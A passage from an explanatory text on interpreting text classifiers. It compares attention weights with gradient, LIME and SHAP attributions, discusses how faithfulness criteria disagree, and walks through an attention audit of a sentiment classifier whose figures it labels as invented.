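Li and colleagues also find that passages chosen by a separate language model are highly plausible, and they train attention to match those passages. The passages show why a code could apply to the record, but not why the coding model chose it, because the language model has no access to the coding model's computation.

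### Using input-importance methods instead

Other researchers don't use attention weights at all. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) notes promising results from gradient-based explanations in medical coding. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova argue for such methods more generally in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observe that researchers who study attention usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. They see no good reason to prefer attention for that goal and that user.

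Their main argument is that input-importance methods typically follow the whole computation from word vectors to output, while attention weights describe one point within it, where each hidden state may already mix information from several words. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients directly. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

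They distinguish between how sensitive the output is to a word and how much the word contributed. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives an estimate of its contribution:

contribution of word i ≈ (gradient of the output with respect to x_i) · x_i

A classifier can be sensitive at a position where the word contributes little, because a different word there would change the result.

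The case for input-importance methods is stronger if attention acts as another layer of encoding, because deleting "superb" reveals the word's influence even if it acted only by shifting attention weight between meaningless tokens. These methods can therefore find influential words under either reading of attention, but they don't show whether a word acted through its content or through the attention weights.

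Bastings and Filippova accept that attention is worth studying in its own right and may be useful for other purposes. They cite work in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. They also warn that deleting words can produce texts unlike those the classifier was trained on, so a drop in probability may be caused by the unusual input rather than the missing word.

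A common reply is that input-importance methods disagree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues measured this in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), using Kendall's τ on 500 test texts per data set. The table shows the average τ for DistilBERT, a small transformer, on IMDB. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers into one score per token, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a neutral input.

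| Method | LIME | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LIME | – | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | – | 0.14 |

LIME and integrated gradients ordered only about 55% of word pairs the same way, and both agreed slightly more with attention than with each other. Agreement was much higher, with a rank correlation of around 0.5, between methods where one is built on the other. It was also substantially higher for an LSTM than for DistilBERT, so the reply is weaker for the recurrent classifiers in most of the attention debate.

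Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the work, says that such a test is objective only if the true ranking is known. This is a good reason not to judge one method by another, but it does not show that attention is any better. They suggest checking whether explanations match human intuition instead, but that would test only plausibility.

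Some disagreement is also to be expected because many of these methods compute different quantities, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. It recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the text into the same units and treat missing words in the same way. Unless they match in these respects, a disagreement between them is weak evidence about their quality.

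The explanation methods also have biases of their own. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained transformers on sequences of 20 full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the classifiers performed at about chance level. For one classifier, the plain gradient still strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients selected positions more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. The classifier could account for part of such a pattern, but different methods gave different patterns for the same classifier. A highlighted full stop can therefore be an artefact of the explanation method as well as of attention.

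In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) use SHAP to explain a transformer's predictions about human rights cases. SHAP estimates each word's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other words. They then keep only the top-ranked tokens, mask the rest and measure how much the predicted probability changes.

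Keeping the top 1% of tokens (about 5 in a 512-token text) moved the probability by 0.129, and keeping the top 10% (about 51) moved it by 0.128. Since keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference, the score may mostly reflect how the classifier responds to a nearly blank text. Keeping the same number of random tokens would test this. The rankings may also be rough, because SHAP used only 128 altered versions of each text.

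El Kacemi and colleagues also added a training penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The shift with the top 10% of tokens kept grew from 0.128 to 0.180, so the explanations became less faithful by this measure, but classification and the differences between demographic groups hardly changed. A change in an explanation score therefore doesn't show that a classifier has become more or less fair.

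### Why "faithful" depends on the test

The statute classifier's explanations for European cases look poor when judged by necessity but good when judged by sufficiency. Both results can be right, because if five sentences describe the same ill-treatment, any one of them may be enough for the prediction without being necessary.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* illustrates such conflicts with a four-feature input that a model scores at 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and each criterion ranks a different explanation highest.

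| Importance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared error when the importance values are used to predict the effect of a change, in this case the removal of one feature. The first explanation predicts those effects perfectly, but its top two features alone keep only 1 of the 20 points because they have little effect without the others. The features interact, so no single list of importance values does best on all three tests.

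The paper compares eight such criteria and argues that they disagree because the meaning of an explanation is left unspecified. Highlighting a set of words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. One has to choose between these meanings before testing the highlights, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using a version of SHAP to choose these reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting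 either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either late payments or enquiries would.

The notice divides responsibility for the score sensibly, but it is poor advice for an applicant who wants to find an error or improve the application. Which words to highlight in a review that says "not good" also depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know what produced the negative verdict may want both words highlighted, while someone looking for the smallest change that would reverse it needs only "not".

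### An audit of a sentiment classifier

This example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how to check an attention map before relying on it. The classifier is an LSTM with one attention layer. The test set has 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, averaging 179 tokens each.

| Check | Invented result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights imposed after training | 84% accuracy | 90% with learned weights |
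| Uniform weights throughout training | 89% accuracy | 90% with learned weights |
| Attention on added token A | 9% in positive reviews | 2% in negative reviews |
| Attention on added token B | 3% in positive reviews | 11% in negative reviews |
| Label predicted from the weights alone | 78% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Five most heavily weighted words deleted | label changes in 24% of reviews | 4% for five random words |

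As in Vashishth and colleagues' tests, the task hardly needs learned attention weights, but the trained classifier does use them, whether to select words, encode the text or both. If replacing them with uniform weights after training had not hurt performance, the auditor would have little reason to examine the map further.

The auditor trains a copy of the classifier with the meaningless tokens A and B added to every review, much as Bai and colleagues did with their default tokens. The attention weight on A and B depends on the class, so it carries information about the label. However, A and B pass through the encoder, so their hidden states may contain content from the review.

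To separate the two, the auditor replaces each token's hidden state with its average over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and keeps the attention weights. Suppose the average value θ · h is +2 for A and −2 for B. Their combined contribution to the total is then:

positive reviews: 0.09 × 2 + 0.03 × (−2) = +0.12

negative reviews: 0.02 × 2 + 0.11 × (−2) = −0.18

The averaged states are the same for every review, so only the weights can cause this difference. If typical totals are +2 and −2, the code through A and B supplies a real but small share of the evidence, 6% to 9%. The result applies to the copy, and the auditor should repeat the test with several random starting points because another training run might not learn the same code.

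A second classifier predicts the label from the original network's attention weights, without the words. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the weights don't encode the label, though a better second classifier might still find a code. At 78%, the weights clearly contain information about the label, but this could also happen when attention only picks out important words, if the weights are more sharply peaked in one class.

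The auditor can narrow this down by using only the weights on commas and words like "the", rescaled to add up to 1 so that a high weight on a word like "dull" does not lower them all. If accuracy falls to 52%, selection explains most of the original result. If it stays at 75%, the weights on neutral words have a pattern of their own. Even then, success in such a test shows that "information is decodable, not that the model uses it" (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The calculation with averaged hidden states addresses whether the model uses the information.

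**Removing the top words.** Deleting the darkest words changes the label six times as often as deleting random words, so the map is useful for finding influential words. Since most random words are neutral, the auditor should also delete random adjectives and verbs. Suppose deleting these changes 15% of labels, while deleting the five words that LIME ranks highest changes 38%. The map is then better than choosing adjectives and verbs at random, but LIME finds more of the words that the prediction depends on.

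Given these results, the map's caption could say that deleting the highlighted words often changes the prediction, but it should not call those words the reasons for the prediction. A user who needs the most influential words should get LIME's list instead.
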